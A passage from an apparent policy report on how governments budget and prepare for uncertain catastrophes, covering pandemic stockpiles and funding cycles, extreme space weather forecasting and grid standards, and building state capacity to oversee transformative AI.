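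The shortfall is slightly overstated, because ASPR based it on the President's request for 2026 and Congress later approved more. The request was $1,783 million for BARDA, BioShield and pandemic flu together and $750 million for the stockpile. ASPR received $2,208 million and $1,000 million respectively, including staff costs (ASPR, 2026). Keeping those levels until 2029 would reduce the gap by about $2 billion.

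ASPR also can't show that the full $66.9 billion would be well spent. The figure is the sum of the agencies' professional judgments of their needs, which deliberately leave out competing priorities, so it doesn't show whether the last billion dollars would be better spent elsewhere. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticises the plan for lacking a cohesive course of action.

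Past budgets also influence the estimates. ASPR estimated the stockpile's unmet need at $6.7 billion in its plan for 2023 to 2027, and at $4.2 billion in its new plan. The figure fell partly because ASPR reduced its estimates for four vaccines and drugs against anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. It did so because their full cost was out of line with what Congress had provided in the past and with what factories could make. A country can therefore appear better prepared because its planners have lowered their estimates of what it needs.

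### What happened to the stocks

Britain's best-known pandemic purchase was its £560 million antiviral stockpile. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2013 that about £424 million of this had gone on Tamiflu, and that the health department had written off £74 million of the drug. The health service had kept such poor storage records during the 2009 flu pandemic that officials could no longer be sure the packs were fit to use.

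That loss was avoidable, but ordinary expiry is part of the price of protection, just as a home insurance premium isn't wasted in a year without a fire. Public accounts record both kinds of loss as write-offs, which makes a well-run stockpile look worse than it is.

The Guardian reported in 2020 that the value of England's pandemic stockpile had fallen from £831 million in 2013 to £506 million in 2019. When Covid-19 reached Britain, about four in five of the stockpiled respirators had passed their expiry dates, according to Channel 4 News, although officials had extended the dates of some after testing them. In June 2019 a government advisory group had recommended buying gowns, but the stockpile still had none when Covid-19 arrived.

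The United States had a similar problem. Officials released about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 the national stockpile held about 12 million, while the health department thought a severe year-long pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The New York Times found in 2021 that anthrax vaccines had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget for most of the previous decade. Buying the vaccines may have been sensible, but budgeting by a list of separate threats makes it easy to spend heavily on one threat and neglect masks, which would help against many.

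The stockpile has a budget of about $1 billion a year, and ASPR values its contents at $11.9 billion. Even if the whole budget went to replacements, renewing the stock would take about twelve years, and many medicines expire sooner than that. Officials test old batches and extend their expiry dates when they can.

Each product that BARDA successfully develops also adds to the stockpile's costs, because it moves into the stockpile and has to be replaced when it expires. ASPR expects up to thirteen products to be added this way by 2029. It estimates that buying and replacing them would cost $126 million in 2025 and $947 million in 2029, nearly as much as the stockpile's entire budget today. ASPR warns that without this money, some products with no other buyers may disappear, and the government may lose what it spent developing them.

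In the meantime, officials are cutting some preparations. In 2025 the stockpile closed two warehouses of protective equipment and one for very cold storage, which freed about $38 million that year for other uses. It also ended its Federal Medical Stations, kits for setting up temporary treatment sites, and began offering them to the states. Nobody can yet say whether that was a mistake, but California gave up its mobile hospitals in much the same way after 2011.

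### Vaccine factories built in advance

A stockpile works only against diseases its planners expected, while a vaccine factory can also help against a new one. The economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Joel Tan estimate that building factories in advance is worth over $500 billion more than waiting. Their program would cost about $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards.

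Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used the record of past epidemics to estimate how often pandemics occur, so their result shares the weaknesses of that record. By a rough calculation, the factory program costs about $200 billion in today's money at a discount rate of 3% to 4%. A net gain of $500 billion therefore requires extra benefits of about $700 billion, and those benefits shrink in proportion to the arrival rate of pandemics. The factories would break even if pandemics came a little under a third as often as the three assumed. An error of that size is possible, but it is larger than the gap between most recent estimates.

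Deciding who would pay is harder, because a country that funded the whole program would receive only part of the return. A government that builds for its own population has an easier decision, although it also has to keep a factory running for decades and may need it for only one pandemic.

Pharos Global Health modelled a flu pandemic under four vaccine technologies. It found that how soon the first doses arrived and how fast the rollout went mattered most, especially when the disease spread quickly. In the model, vaccines that companies can make rapidly, notably mRNA and recombinant ones, together with money to expand production, prevented substantially more deaths than highly effective vaccines that arrived later.

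The United States already pays for fast production of flu vaccine. BARDA has contracts with makers of seasonal flu vaccine, and its target is 660 million doses of the active ingredient, nearly two for every American, within six months of the companies' receiving the new virus. ASPR counts the target as met in 2025. But in August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections. Britain, by contrast, has a ten-year partnership with the mRNA company Moderna, which has built a laboratory in Oxfordshire and makes vaccines in the country, according to the UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. If Pharos is right about the value of speed, the United States lost a lot by cancelling its projects, although the Pharos model assumes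 that the fast vaccines work.

### Panic and neglect

Specialists call the pattern in these histories the cycle of panic and neglect. A health emergency brings attention and money, and both fade soon after it ends. Madhav and colleagues blame this partly on a lack of estimates of how likely a pandemic is. Without them, officials can't weigh preparation against other needs and tend to treat pandemics as random misfortune. Sharma and colleagues point to tight budgets, the difficulty of preparing for something hypothetical, and the weak incentive to pay for protection that also benefits other countries. They think Covid-19 made matters worse in many societies by turning indifference to public health measures into active resistance.

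The spending cycle can't be a reasonable response to changing risk. Four flu pandemics began in the hundred years before 2020, which suggests about a 4% chance of a pandemic starting in any given year. Including Covid-19 raises the count to five and the chance to about 5%. A ministry that budgeted in proportion to that chance would have raised its spending by a quarter and kept it there.

In the United States, by contrast, emergency funding rose and fell while the stockpile's regular budget barely changed. The US health department (HHS) asked for $20 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness in its 2024 budget, but Congress didn't provide it. In the March 2024 spending package, Congress instead took back $4.3 billion of Covid-19 money and gave the stockpile an extra $15 million (Axios, 2024). The stockpile's regular budget rose only from $965 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2026,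 which is less than inflation.

Voters may be part of the reason governments underspend on preparedness. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending with votes, county by county, in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid out more disaster relief, but it gained nothing from spending on preparedness. A president who cared only about re-election would therefore favor relief, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

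Their evidence is about storms and floods, which strike particular counties and lead to visible payments. Pandemics hit everywhere at once, so they don't allow the same comparison. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and the next project may return less. But the basic problem is probably even worse for pandemics, because families know when they have received a relief cheque, but nobody can identify the people who survived because supplies had been stockpiled.

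The newest American cuts fit this explanation less well, because they came from the administration while Congress resisted. Leader's Edge (2025) reported that federal agencies working on biological threats had more than $20 billion a year in 2024, and that the second Trump administration began cutting or closing many of their programs early in 2025. Congress then passed a health, labor and education budget 29.9% larger than the President had requested, and it became law on 3 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*). The President again asked for less for 2027, and proposed ending $240 million a year in grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies. Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, expects Congress to reject the administration's wider plan for the health department a second time.

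### Money that lasts longer than a year

One remedy is to protect the money from yearly budget decisions. In 2004, Congress set aside about $5.6 billion for Project BioShield over ten years, so that companies could count on a buyer before they spent years on a product. After that, Congress moved the program to yearly budgets. The American flu program still has some protection, because $280 million of its $308 million never expires and officials can carry it over to a year when a dangerous strain appears.

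Britain's spending reviews cover several years, but some projects take much longer. The government is spending £250 million during this parliament on a new biosecurity centre at Harlow in Essex, and expects the whole site to be working by 2038. If the chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 is 2–3% a year, the chance of another before then is about 20–30%. The centre may still be worth building, since the existing laboratories continue to work in the meantime, but it will need support from several governments in a row.

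Seidman, Akodu and colleagues report in *An "Always On" Approach to Health Care and Public Health Systems* that the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare, raised only a fraction of its target. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement, with 124 countries in favour and none against. Drug companies that take part would aim to set aside 20% of their pandemic products for the World Health Organization to distribute. But the agreement doesn't oblige any country to spend a particular sum, and countries can't ratify it until they have adopted an annex on sharing virus samples and the resulting benefits. The United States took no part in the final negotiations.

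Sharma and colleagues recommend arranging emergency finance in advance, with clear triggers that release it quickly. The World Bank tried this in 2017 by selling bonds whose investors would lose money in a pandemic, with that money going to poor countries. The bonds would pay out only if the outbreak had lasted at least twelve weeks and was still growing. They paid out about $196 million for Covid-19 in spring 2020, after the disease had spread around the world. The strict conditions protected investors from false alarms, but the countries received the money too late for the early response that would have helped most.

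### Exercises and unfinished lessons

Pandemic exercises cost little compared with stockpiles, but Britain's record suggests that acting on the results is harder than holding the exercises. In 2016 a large exercise called Cygnus simulated a severe flu pandemic, and its organisers concluded that the country's plans were insufficient. The Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had completed only 8 of Cygnus's 22 recommendations by June 2020, partly because they had paused the work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Another 2016 exercise, Alice, simulated a coronavirus outbreak, but nobody properly followed up the questions it raised about contact tracing and protective equipment.

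The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide exercise at least every three years. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, which it calls the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Every department took part, along with local emergency planners. The exercise simulated a pandemic of an enterovirus, from a group that usually causes mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness*. Using a virus other than flu or a coronavirus tested whether the plans had become more flexible. Early findings included confusion about who makes which decisions, especially in local government. The government planned a further phase on recovery for 2026 and promised a full report by the winter.

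### Capacity in daily use

Seidman and colleagues propose "Always On" systems, in which the staff, laboratories and clinics needed for an emergency also do useful work every day. Their best example is Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested Covid-19 treatments on hospital patients. Because it used a research network that already worked inside ordinary hospitals, it quickly identified drugs that saved lives and others that had no effect. In South Africa, research centres for HIV and tuberculosis switched to reading the genomes of the new virus. Without such everyday capacity, Nigeria wasted more than a million Covid-19 vaccine doses, partly because it lacked storage and people had trouble reaching the vaccine.

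If the ministry's finished capability also did enough routine work to cover its upkeep of 5 a year, the break-even rate would fall from 0.9% a year to about 0.35%, below even the lowest expert's estimate of 0.5%. All three experts would then agree that the ministry should build, though they would still disagree about the date by generations. The political gain may be larger still, because voters can see an open clinic and a minister can defend it in a year without an emergency.

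Keeping pandemic capacity in everyday use has limits. Seidman and colleagues aren't sure that Africa's demand for routine vaccines could keep new regional factories in business. Capacity that is busy every day may also have little to spare in a crisis, so a hospital that fills its emergency beds with ordinary patients has to be able to empty them. Some of what governments need has almost no everyday use. Flu vaccine factories can earn money every winter, but treatments for smallpox or botulism will sit in a warehouse until they expire and somebody has to pay to replace them.

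## How governments plan for extreme space weather

Estimates of how often a solar storm like the one in 1859 hits Earth differ by more than a factor of ten, while recent estimates of how often a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 begins differ by less than a factor of two. The solar storm estimates fall on both sides of the ministry's break-even rate of 0.9% a year. Despite this disagreement, governments have written strategies, set an engineering standard for power grids and launched a new satellite.

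### What a severe storm does

The worst storms begin when the sun throws out a large cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection. Depending on its speed, the cloud reaches Earth in anywhere from less than a day to four days. If its magnetic field points the opposite way to Earth's, the two fields connect, and the magnetic field at the ground can fluctuate violently for hours.

These fluctuations drive electric currents through the ground and into long power lines. The currents push transformers, which change the voltage on a grid, outside their normal working range. The transformers then heat up and draw power that the grid needs to keep its voltage steady, and protective equipment may switch off when the grid depends on it.

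Storms also heat the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases drag on low satellites. Radiation can damage satellite electronics, and aircraft can lose long-distance radio and accurate GPS positions. People on board also receive more radiation. During a solar outburst in November 2025, radiation on a transatlantic flight was 43% higher than usual, according to *Last Year’s Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation* (Lee, 2026).

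Scientists usually rate storms by the Dst index, an hourly measure of how far Earth's magnetic field near the equator departs from normal, in nanotesla (nT). The index stays between −20 and 20 on a quiet day and falls further below zero in stronger storms.

The 1859 storm is called the Carrington event, after the astronomer who saw the preceding flare. Some telegraph stations stopped working for hours, but *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, Serra and colleagues, 2019) reports no evidence that this affected the economy. In March 1989, a storm of −589 nT brought down the Hydro-Québec power grid in about 90 seconds. Six million people lost electricity, most for about nine hours.

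In May 2024, Earth had its strongest geomagnetic storm in two decades, at about −400 nT. Some American farmers stopped planting because their GPS-guided tractors couldn't steer accurately, and thousands of satellites had to fire their thrusters to maintain altitude. Power companies had about a day's warning, and New Zealand's grid operator switched off some lines as a precaution. No large grid failed.

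### Twelve percent or one percent

*On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (Riley, 2012) put the chance of another storm of −850 nT or stronger, a common estimate for the 1859 storm, at about 12% in a decade. Moriña and colleagues put it at 0.92% for 2018 to 2027, with a 95% range of 0.46% to 1.87%. These correspond to rates of about 1.3% and 0.09% a year, so Riley's estimate is about 14 times higher.

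Hourly Dst records begin in 1957, and no storm since then has reached −600 nT. To estimate the odds of a −850 nT storm, researchers have to extend a curve beyond the strongest storm in those records. Their estimates differ mostly because they use curves of different shapes, not because one side has much better data.

Riley used a power law, in which doubling a storm's strength always divides its frequency by the same number. Moriña and colleagues found that an exponential tail fitted better, in which adding a fixed amount to a storm's strength divides its frequency by the same number. In their model, each extra 100 nT makes the typical wait about 3.4 times as long. Working back from the published figures shows how fast the two curves separate:

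| Increase in storm strength | Times rarer under the power law | Times rarer under the exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| From −600 to −850 nT | 3 | 21 |
| From −850 to −1,760 nT | 8 | more than 50,000 |

Because strong storms come in clusters, Moriña and colleagues also let the arrival rate fall as quiet years pass instead of keeping it constant. This raises their estimate for the coming decade. Their figures imply an average wait of about 2,000 years for a −850 nT storm, and a constant rate with that average would give a lower chance, only 0.5% a decade. Their estimate is probably low because of the tail of their distribution of storm strengths.

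Riley and Love (2017) compared estimates from two curves in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*. A power law gave a 10.3% chance of an extreme storm per decade (95% range 0.9% to 18.7%), and a lognormal curve, whose tail falls faster, gave 3.0% (0.6% to 9.0%). Nearly all of the lognormal range lies inside the power-law range. Riley and Love added that both estimates may be too high if the sun is entering a quieter period.

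The review *Extreme solar events* (2022) lists published waiting times for a −850 nT storm ranging from 49 to 333 years, with a median of 93. The median implies a chance of about 10% per decade, close to Riley's first estimate. But most of the studies rely on the same Dst record, so the median deserves less weight than it would if they were independent. In *An Ensemble Approach to Extreme Space Weather Event Probability*, Jonas (2015) proposed treating the published estimates as a group, much as the ministry pooled its experts' judgments.

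Neither side's model supports the idea that a long quiet spell brings the next storm closer, despite headlines such as RNTF's *The solar storm of the century is overdue* (2026).

### One storm in 1921

The record of storms since 1859 could in principle settle the dispute. In 2019 Jeffrey Love, Hisashi Hayakawa and Edward Cliver reconstructed a storm from May 1921 and estimated its strength at about −907 ± 130 nT, which would make it as strong as the 1859 storm by many estimates. Moriña and colleagues had assumed that no storm that strong had happened since 1859.

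If the 1921 storm reached −850 nT, the record after 1859 has one extreme storm after 62 years and then 105 years without another. That history is about 1.6 times as likely under Riley's rate as under the model of Moriña and colleagues. If the 1921 storm fell just short of −850 nT, the record has 167 years without an extreme storm, which is about seven times as likely under Moriña and colleagues' model as under Riley's rate. Both comparisons leave out the 1859 storm, which is the cautious choice because nobody would be asking about storms of that size if it hadn't happened. The evidence since 1859 therefore favors Riley's rate weakly or Moriña and colleagues' model fairly strongly, depending on the size of a storm that nobody measured with modern instruments.

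The strength of the 1859 storm is also in doubt. An early estimate was −1,760 nT, while more recent ones are around −900 nT. Experts disagree far more about how often storms of the higher strength occur than about the lower. Riley gave a storm of −1,760 nT a 1.5% chance per decade, and Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues (2012), in *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms*, expected one about every 500 years. Moriña and colleagues put the chance at 0.0005% per decade.

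*A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) fits a curve to storms from 1957 to 2014 and finds an upper limit of about −851 nT, which would make the 1859 storm the worst case. But one simulation suggests that a coronal mass ejection that missed Earth in July 2012 would have caused a stronger storm, of −1,182 nT, if it had hit directly.

A global index may also be the wrong measure for a power company. *A Carrington-like geomagnetic storm observed in the 21st century* (2015) describes a disturbance recorded at a Hungarian observatory in October 2003 that was very similar to the one recorded at Bombay's observatory in 1859. The global index stayed above −400 nT throughout the 2003 storm. Grids fail locally, so a country can experience a disturbance like the one in 1859 during a storm that is much weaker on average across the world.

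### Evidence of much larger events

Tree rings and ice preserve a longer record of a related danger, bursts of fast particles from the sun. They trap radioactive carbon and beryllium that the particles create in the atmosphere. *Occurrence of extreme solar particle events* (Usoskin and Kovaltsov, 2012) lists 19 candidates for extreme particle storms in the last 11,400 years, about one every 600 years. The record doesn't support a strong particle storm in 1859, so a solar storm can be extreme for power grids but fairly ordinary for radiation.

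In the same year, Fusa Miyake and colleagues reported a sudden jump in radioactive carbon in Japanese tree rings from 774 and 775. Researchers have since found a handful of similar jumps over about 14,000 years and attribute them to particle storms at least ten times as strong as any that instruments have measured. Such a storm would threaten satellites, astronauts and high-flying aircraft, but nobody knows whether a magnetic storm of similar size would come with it.

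Valeriy Vasilyev and colleagues (2024) studied about 56,000 stars similar to the sun and found that such a star produces a huge flare roughly once a century. If the sun did the same and each flare brought a particle storm, tree rings would show about a hundred storms in the last 10,000 years, but they show far fewer. Either those stars differ from the sun in some way that astronomers haven't identified, or the biggest flares seldom send particles towards Earth.

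### National strategies

Britain began planning for space weather after an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010 and officials looked for other natural hazards they had overlooked. They asked scientists for reasonable worst-case scenarios, and Mike Hapgood and colleagues wrote one for each kind of infrastructure, such as power or satellites. Officials could then ask each industry what it would do in its scenario without first agreeing on how likely that scenario was.

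The Royal Academy of Engineering estimated in 2013 that a storm like the one in 1859 could damage 13 large transformers in Great Britain. Most sites have a spare, so only about two places would lose their connection to the grid, and repairs would take weeks or months. This would be serious, but far milder than the continent-wide blackouts in some American scenarios.

The dispute over the odds would still affect the likelihood band an 1859-scale storm gets in the National Risk Register. At Riley's rate, such a storm has a 6% chance of happening within five years, which falls in band 4. The rate from Moriña and colleagues gives just under 0.5%, which falls in band 2. A storm that comes once a century has a 4.9% chance over the same period, just below the line between bands 3 and 4.

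The UK government's current strategy dates from September 2021 and covers risk assessment, preparation, response and recovery. Much of it relies on forecasts from the Met Office, the national weather service, which has run a round-the-clock space weather centre since 2014. A five-year, £20 million research program called SWIMMR has since added forecasting tools that are already in use, according to WebWire's *UK strengthens defenses against severe solar storms*.

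The United States published its first national space weather strategy in 2015. In 2018 it published benchmarks for a once-in-100-years storm and for the strongest storm that is theoretically possible, so that agencies could plan against the same numbers. It revised the strategy in 2019. The PROSWIFT Act, which became law in October 2020, directs NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, to improve its space weather observations and secure a reliable backup for them.

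The European Union is further behind. *Space weather & Critical Infrastructures* (2017), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), warned that an extreme storm could overwhelm a single nation's ability to respond. A newer study for the Commission finds that the EU would need further investment even with a full space weather service in place by 2040, The Brussels Times reported in August in *EU warned space weather protection still inadequate despite plans for 2040 upgrade* (2026).

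### What forecasts are worth

A forecast can't stop a storm, but it gives grid operators time to act. They can bring lines back from maintenance, run more generators and reduce the power flowing over long distances. The economist Edward Oughton and colleagues (2019) estimated what this is worth to Britain in a 1859-scale storm, which they treated as a once-in-100-years event:

| Forecasting available | Loss to the UK economy |
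|---|---|
| None | £15.9 billion |
| Existing capability | £2.9 billion |
| Improved capability after further investment | £0.9 billion |

Existing forecasts therefore avert about £13 billion of losses per storm, which is worth £166 million a year at Riley's rate and £12 million a year at Moriña and colleagues' rate. The Met Office's centre received £4.6 million for its first three years. At that cost it would pay for itself even if such a storm came only once in about 8,000 years, so both sides in the dispute should support it. This calculation overstates the centre's value for money, though, because the forecasts depend on satellites that other countries pay for.

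Improved forecasting would avert another £2 billion in losses per storm, worth £26 million a year at Riley's rate and just under £2 million at the lower rate. SWIMMR cost about £4 million a year while it ran. If an investment of that size achieved the whole improvement, it would be worth its cost at Riley's rate but not at the lower one, unless it also helped in smaller storms.

Jonathan Eastwood and colleagues (2018) used the smaller storms of 2003 and 1989, along with the 1859 storm, to represent events that come once in 10, 30 and 100 years. They calculated the losses from power cuts in Europe under different assumptions about forecasts and the strength of the grid, but found the available data too uneven between regions to estimate a total for the world.

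Oughton and colleagues (2017) estimated that a blackout would cost the United States $6.2 billion a day if it hit only the most northern states, with 8% of the population, and $41.5 billion a day if it hit 66% of the population. Losses abroad through supply chains would add $0.8 billion and $7 billion a day, respectively. NOAA's next pair of monitoring satellites will cost about $2.3 billion, or roughly $140 million a year from 2022 to 2038. If their warnings shortened a blackout by one day, the satellites would break even at a 2% yearly chance of a storm that caused the smaller blackout, or a 0.3% chance of one that caused the larger. At Riley's rate they would break even only for the larger blackout, and at Moriña and colleagues' rate for neither. But the satellites will also help with storms like those of 1989 and 2024, which are much more common.

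Experts disagree even more about the damage than about the odds. The European Space Agency's *Understanding the space weather issue* puts the cost of one extreme event in Europe at up to €15 billion. The insurance market Lloyd's puts Europe's losses from its scenario at $697 billion over five years, according to Enlit World's *Why space weather is the next frontier for grid resiliency*. The Lloyd's figure is more than forty times as large, though it probably includes more kinds of loss.

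Lloyd's, in *Counting the economic cost*, estimates a worldwide loss of $2.4 trillion and an expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) of $17 billion, which implies a probability of about 0.7%. That is about half of Riley's rate if it is the chance in one year, but only about one and a half times Moriña and colleagues' rate if it covers all five years of the scenario.

Much of the disagreement about damage is about transformers. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, judged that the most likely result of a severe storm was a voltage collapse, as in Quebec, after which operators can usually restart the grid within hours or days. Other engineers feared that a storm would destroy hundreds of large transformers, each of which can take a year or more to replace. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Helios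 Solar Storm Scenario* (2020) uses a collapse of the whole US power system as a stress test. Forecasts and drills are the natural preparation for a voltage collapse, but replacing hundreds of transformers would require spares ordered years earlier.

### The last hour

Forecasters get the first of two chances to warn when a coronagraph, a telescope that blocks out the sun's disc, shows a cloud leaving the sun. This gives one to four days' notice, according to NOAA (2024). But nobody can yet tell from such images which way the cloud's magnetic field points, and a cloud whose field points the same way as Earth's does little harm.

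The second chance comes when the cloud passes satellites at a point called L1, about 1.6 million kilometres from Earth towards the sun, which measure its magnetic field directly. NOAA expects this to give 15 to 60 minutes of warning. The strongest storms tend to give the least time because their clouds move fastest. A cloud travelling at 450 kilometres a second takes about an hour to get from L1 to Earth. The cloud of 1859 took about 18 hours to travel from the sun to Earth, an average of 2,300 kilometres a second, and at that speed the distance from L1 takes about 12 minutes.

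NOAA's newest satellite, SOLAR-1, entered service in June 2026, according to SatNews' *NOAA Activates First Dedicated U.S. Space Weather Satellite* (2026). PreventionWeb's *NOAA’s SOLAR-1 enters new era of space weather monitoring* reports that SOLAR-1's measurements reach forecasters within five minutes. Its images arrive within 30 minutes, while those from an older observatory can take up to eight hours. In a repeat of the 1859 storm, operators might still have only about seven minutes between receiving the data and being hit by the storm. That is too little time to write a plan, find the right manager and get permission to cut off customers, so the final warning helps only operators who have already agreed on their actions and practiced them.

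Grid operators can use the kind of staged plan that water managers use. When a cloud leaves the sun, an operator can take steps that cost little if the storm turns out to be weak, such as postponing maintenance. It can then wait for the measurement at L1 before taking expensive steps, such as switching off lines.

More distant satellites could lengthen the final warning. HENON, a European satellite the size of a shoebox, should launch in early 2027 towards a point ten times farther from Earth than L1. It could extend the warning from about 15 minutes to nearly three hours, according to Space Daily's *In early 2027, a shoebox-sized CubeSat called HENON will set off for* (2026). ESA also plans to launch a larger satellite, Vigil, in 2031 to watch the sun from the side and spot dangerous regions before they face Earth.

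### What exercises and audits found

In May 2024, US agencies held a two-day exercise that simulated a series of extreme storms in 2028, when astronauts would be on a mission to the Moon. The exercise ended the day before a real storm began. Participants found they couldn't tell how bad a simulated storm would be until about half an hour before it arrived. Many didn't know what a technical warning meant for their own systems, and they asked for plain-language messages prepared in advance. They also wanted more monitoring satellites and to work more closely with other countries.

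In autumn 2025, before launching the Earth observation satellite Sentinel-1D, ESA's mission controllers rehearsed for a solar storm on the scale of the one in 1859. The simulation included failing navigation, damaged electronics and many collision warnings that were too uncertain to act on. The controllers concluded that such a storm would leave no good options and that the aim would be to limit the damage.

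The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) evaluated the SOLAR-1 satellite under its earlier name, SWFO-L1. The satellite will cost an estimated $693 million through 2030, almost exactly the baseline of $692.8 million in NOAA (2023). The auditors found that the program had made adequate progress, but that engineers had done a vibration test with a stand-in for the part that releases the satellite from the rocket, without the required formal waiver. The program also skipped a session for sharing lessons with other teams, although ten of its eleven lessons could have helped them.

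The most important finding for a budget is that NOAA has no policy for keeping space weather observations going. It has rules for its ordinary weather satellites on how often to launch replacements and what to do if one fails, but none for satellites at L1. The three older satellites there are more than 10, more than 25 and almost 30 years old, all well past their planned lives. NOAA agreed to develop a policy.

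The gap matters because the schedule has little slack. SOLAR-1 should last five years, and NOAA's 2024 plan has the first successor launching in fiscal year 2029, with about one year of overlap. SOLAR-1 launched 11 months late because it shared a rocket with a delayed NASA mission, and a similar delay to its successor would use up nearly all the overlap. The successors will have their own rockets, which lowers that risk. The second will launch in 2031 or later.

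Political support is also uncertain. In April 2025, less than a year after the strongest storm in two decades, the White House budget office told NOAA to plan the transfer of space weather forecasting to the Department of Homeland Security (OMB (2025)). That August, internal budget instructions trimmed a space weather program, according to Defense-Aerospace's *NOAA budget cuts threaten DoD weather data and Indo-Pacific forecasting capabilities* (2025). The transfer seems not to have happened, since the forecasting centre was still part of NOAA when SOLAR-1 entered service, and the head of NOAA's National Weather Service testified at the House Science Committee's *Weathering the Solar Storm* (2026) hearing in November. But the episode resembles governments' neglect of pandemic preparation once an emergency has passed.

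### The 100-year grid standard

Warnings don't help a grid that can't survive the storm even with its operators at their posts. In 2013 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American electricity transmission, ordered NERC to write a standard for solar storms. The result, TPL-007, requires companies to check their grids against a benchmark storm that should occur about once in 100 years. The benchmark sets the strength of the electric field that the storm creates in the ground:

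field = 8 volts per kilometre × α × β, where α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × L)

L is the distance from the magnetic equator in degrees of latitude, and β adjusts for the local rock and equals 1 for Quebec's. Over rock like Quebec's, the benchmark is about 8 volts per kilometre at 60 degrees, 2.5 at 50 degrees and 0.8 at 40 degrees. Companies calculate the currents that this field would drive through their grids, check whether voltages would stay stable and whether large transformers would overheat, and repeat the assessment at least every five years. If a grid fails the assessment, the company must write a plan to fix it and has up to four years to install any new equipment. The first full assessments were not due until the early 2020s, more than 30 years after Quebec's blackout.

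Critics argued that the benchmark was too low, partly because it came from about 20 years of magnetic records in northern Europe and averaged the field over a wide area. FERC approved the standard in 2016 but told NERC to account for stronger local fields. NERC added a second test at 12 volts per kilometre.

A benchmark based on a 100-year storm is less sensitive to disputed odds than it might seem. Riley's power law puts the strength of that storm at about −925 nT, and Moriña and colleagues' model puts it at about −600 nT. These estimates differ by a factor of only about 1.5, while estimates of how often a −850 nT storm occurs differ by a factor of 14. The gap in strength is smaller because storms quickly become rarer as they get stronger. An engineer can cover it with a safety margin. The second test happens to add a margin of the same size, using 12 V/km instead of 8, although ground electric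 fields and the Dst index measure different things.

Local geology can matter more than how often storms occur. Love and colleagues (2018) estimated the 100-year electric field at 61 sites in the Mid-Atlantic states and got values from 0.04 volts per kilometre in southern Pennsylvania to 24 in central Virginia. A long power line averages over many such points, but a power company would probably still learn more from surveying the rock under its lines than from another study of storm frequency.

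The weakness of the 100-year level is that nobody derived it from costs and benefits. A transformer with a 40-year life has about a one in three chance of facing a stronger storm. Preparing for a much rarer storm is sensible when the protection costs almost nothing, as with changing the settings on protective equipment. For a warehouse of spare transformers, the 100-year level may be too demanding if Moriña and colleagues are right about how rare extreme storms are.

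Testing a grid at a single level also reveals little about how it would behave above that level. Two grids can both pass at 8 volts per kilometre, and one may lose a few lines at 12 while the other collapses. TPL-007's second test helps with this, and a company could go further by raising the field step by step until its model grid fails. It would then know which equipment fails first and how much protecting it would cost, before anyone had to decide whether Riley's rate or Moriña and colleagues' was more accurate.

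## Government capacity for transformative AI

Five pandemics have started in about a century, and space weather researchers have at least the solar storm of 1859 as a precedent. Transformative AI has never arrived, so any rate estimated from history depends on which past events the planner treats as comparable.

One way to estimate the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year is to count earlier changes of the same size. There were two in roughly 12,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or about 1 in 6,000 a year. Another way is to count the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build such AI. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an event that has not happened in n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. That chance is 1 in 72, or 1.4%, counting from 1956, when AI research became a field, and 1 in 16,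 or 6%, counting from 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images.

The highest of these rates is nearly 400 times the lowest, and the record does not show which clock is right. The loss is just as hard to estimate. The ministry's experts all agreed that a finished capability would avert a loss of 1,000, but people disagree about what harm AI would do and which preparations would help.

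### Building capacity without choosing a forecast

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but quickly build the ability to regulate it well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
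2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology with major military as well as civilian uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the AI exists.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption, but Ord's 20% chance within five years is enough to satisfy it, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives about 20% by 2039. They support the third by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which even people who usually oppose regulation don't want private citizens to buy.

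The fourth assumption matters most for a budget. Winter and Bullock support it with the general argument that it takes time to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write powers that are both lawful and flexible. Recent experience mostly supports them. The UK set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department, reports that by March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Laws can take longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025. A British cyber security bill introduced by DSIT in November 2025 was still not law a year later.

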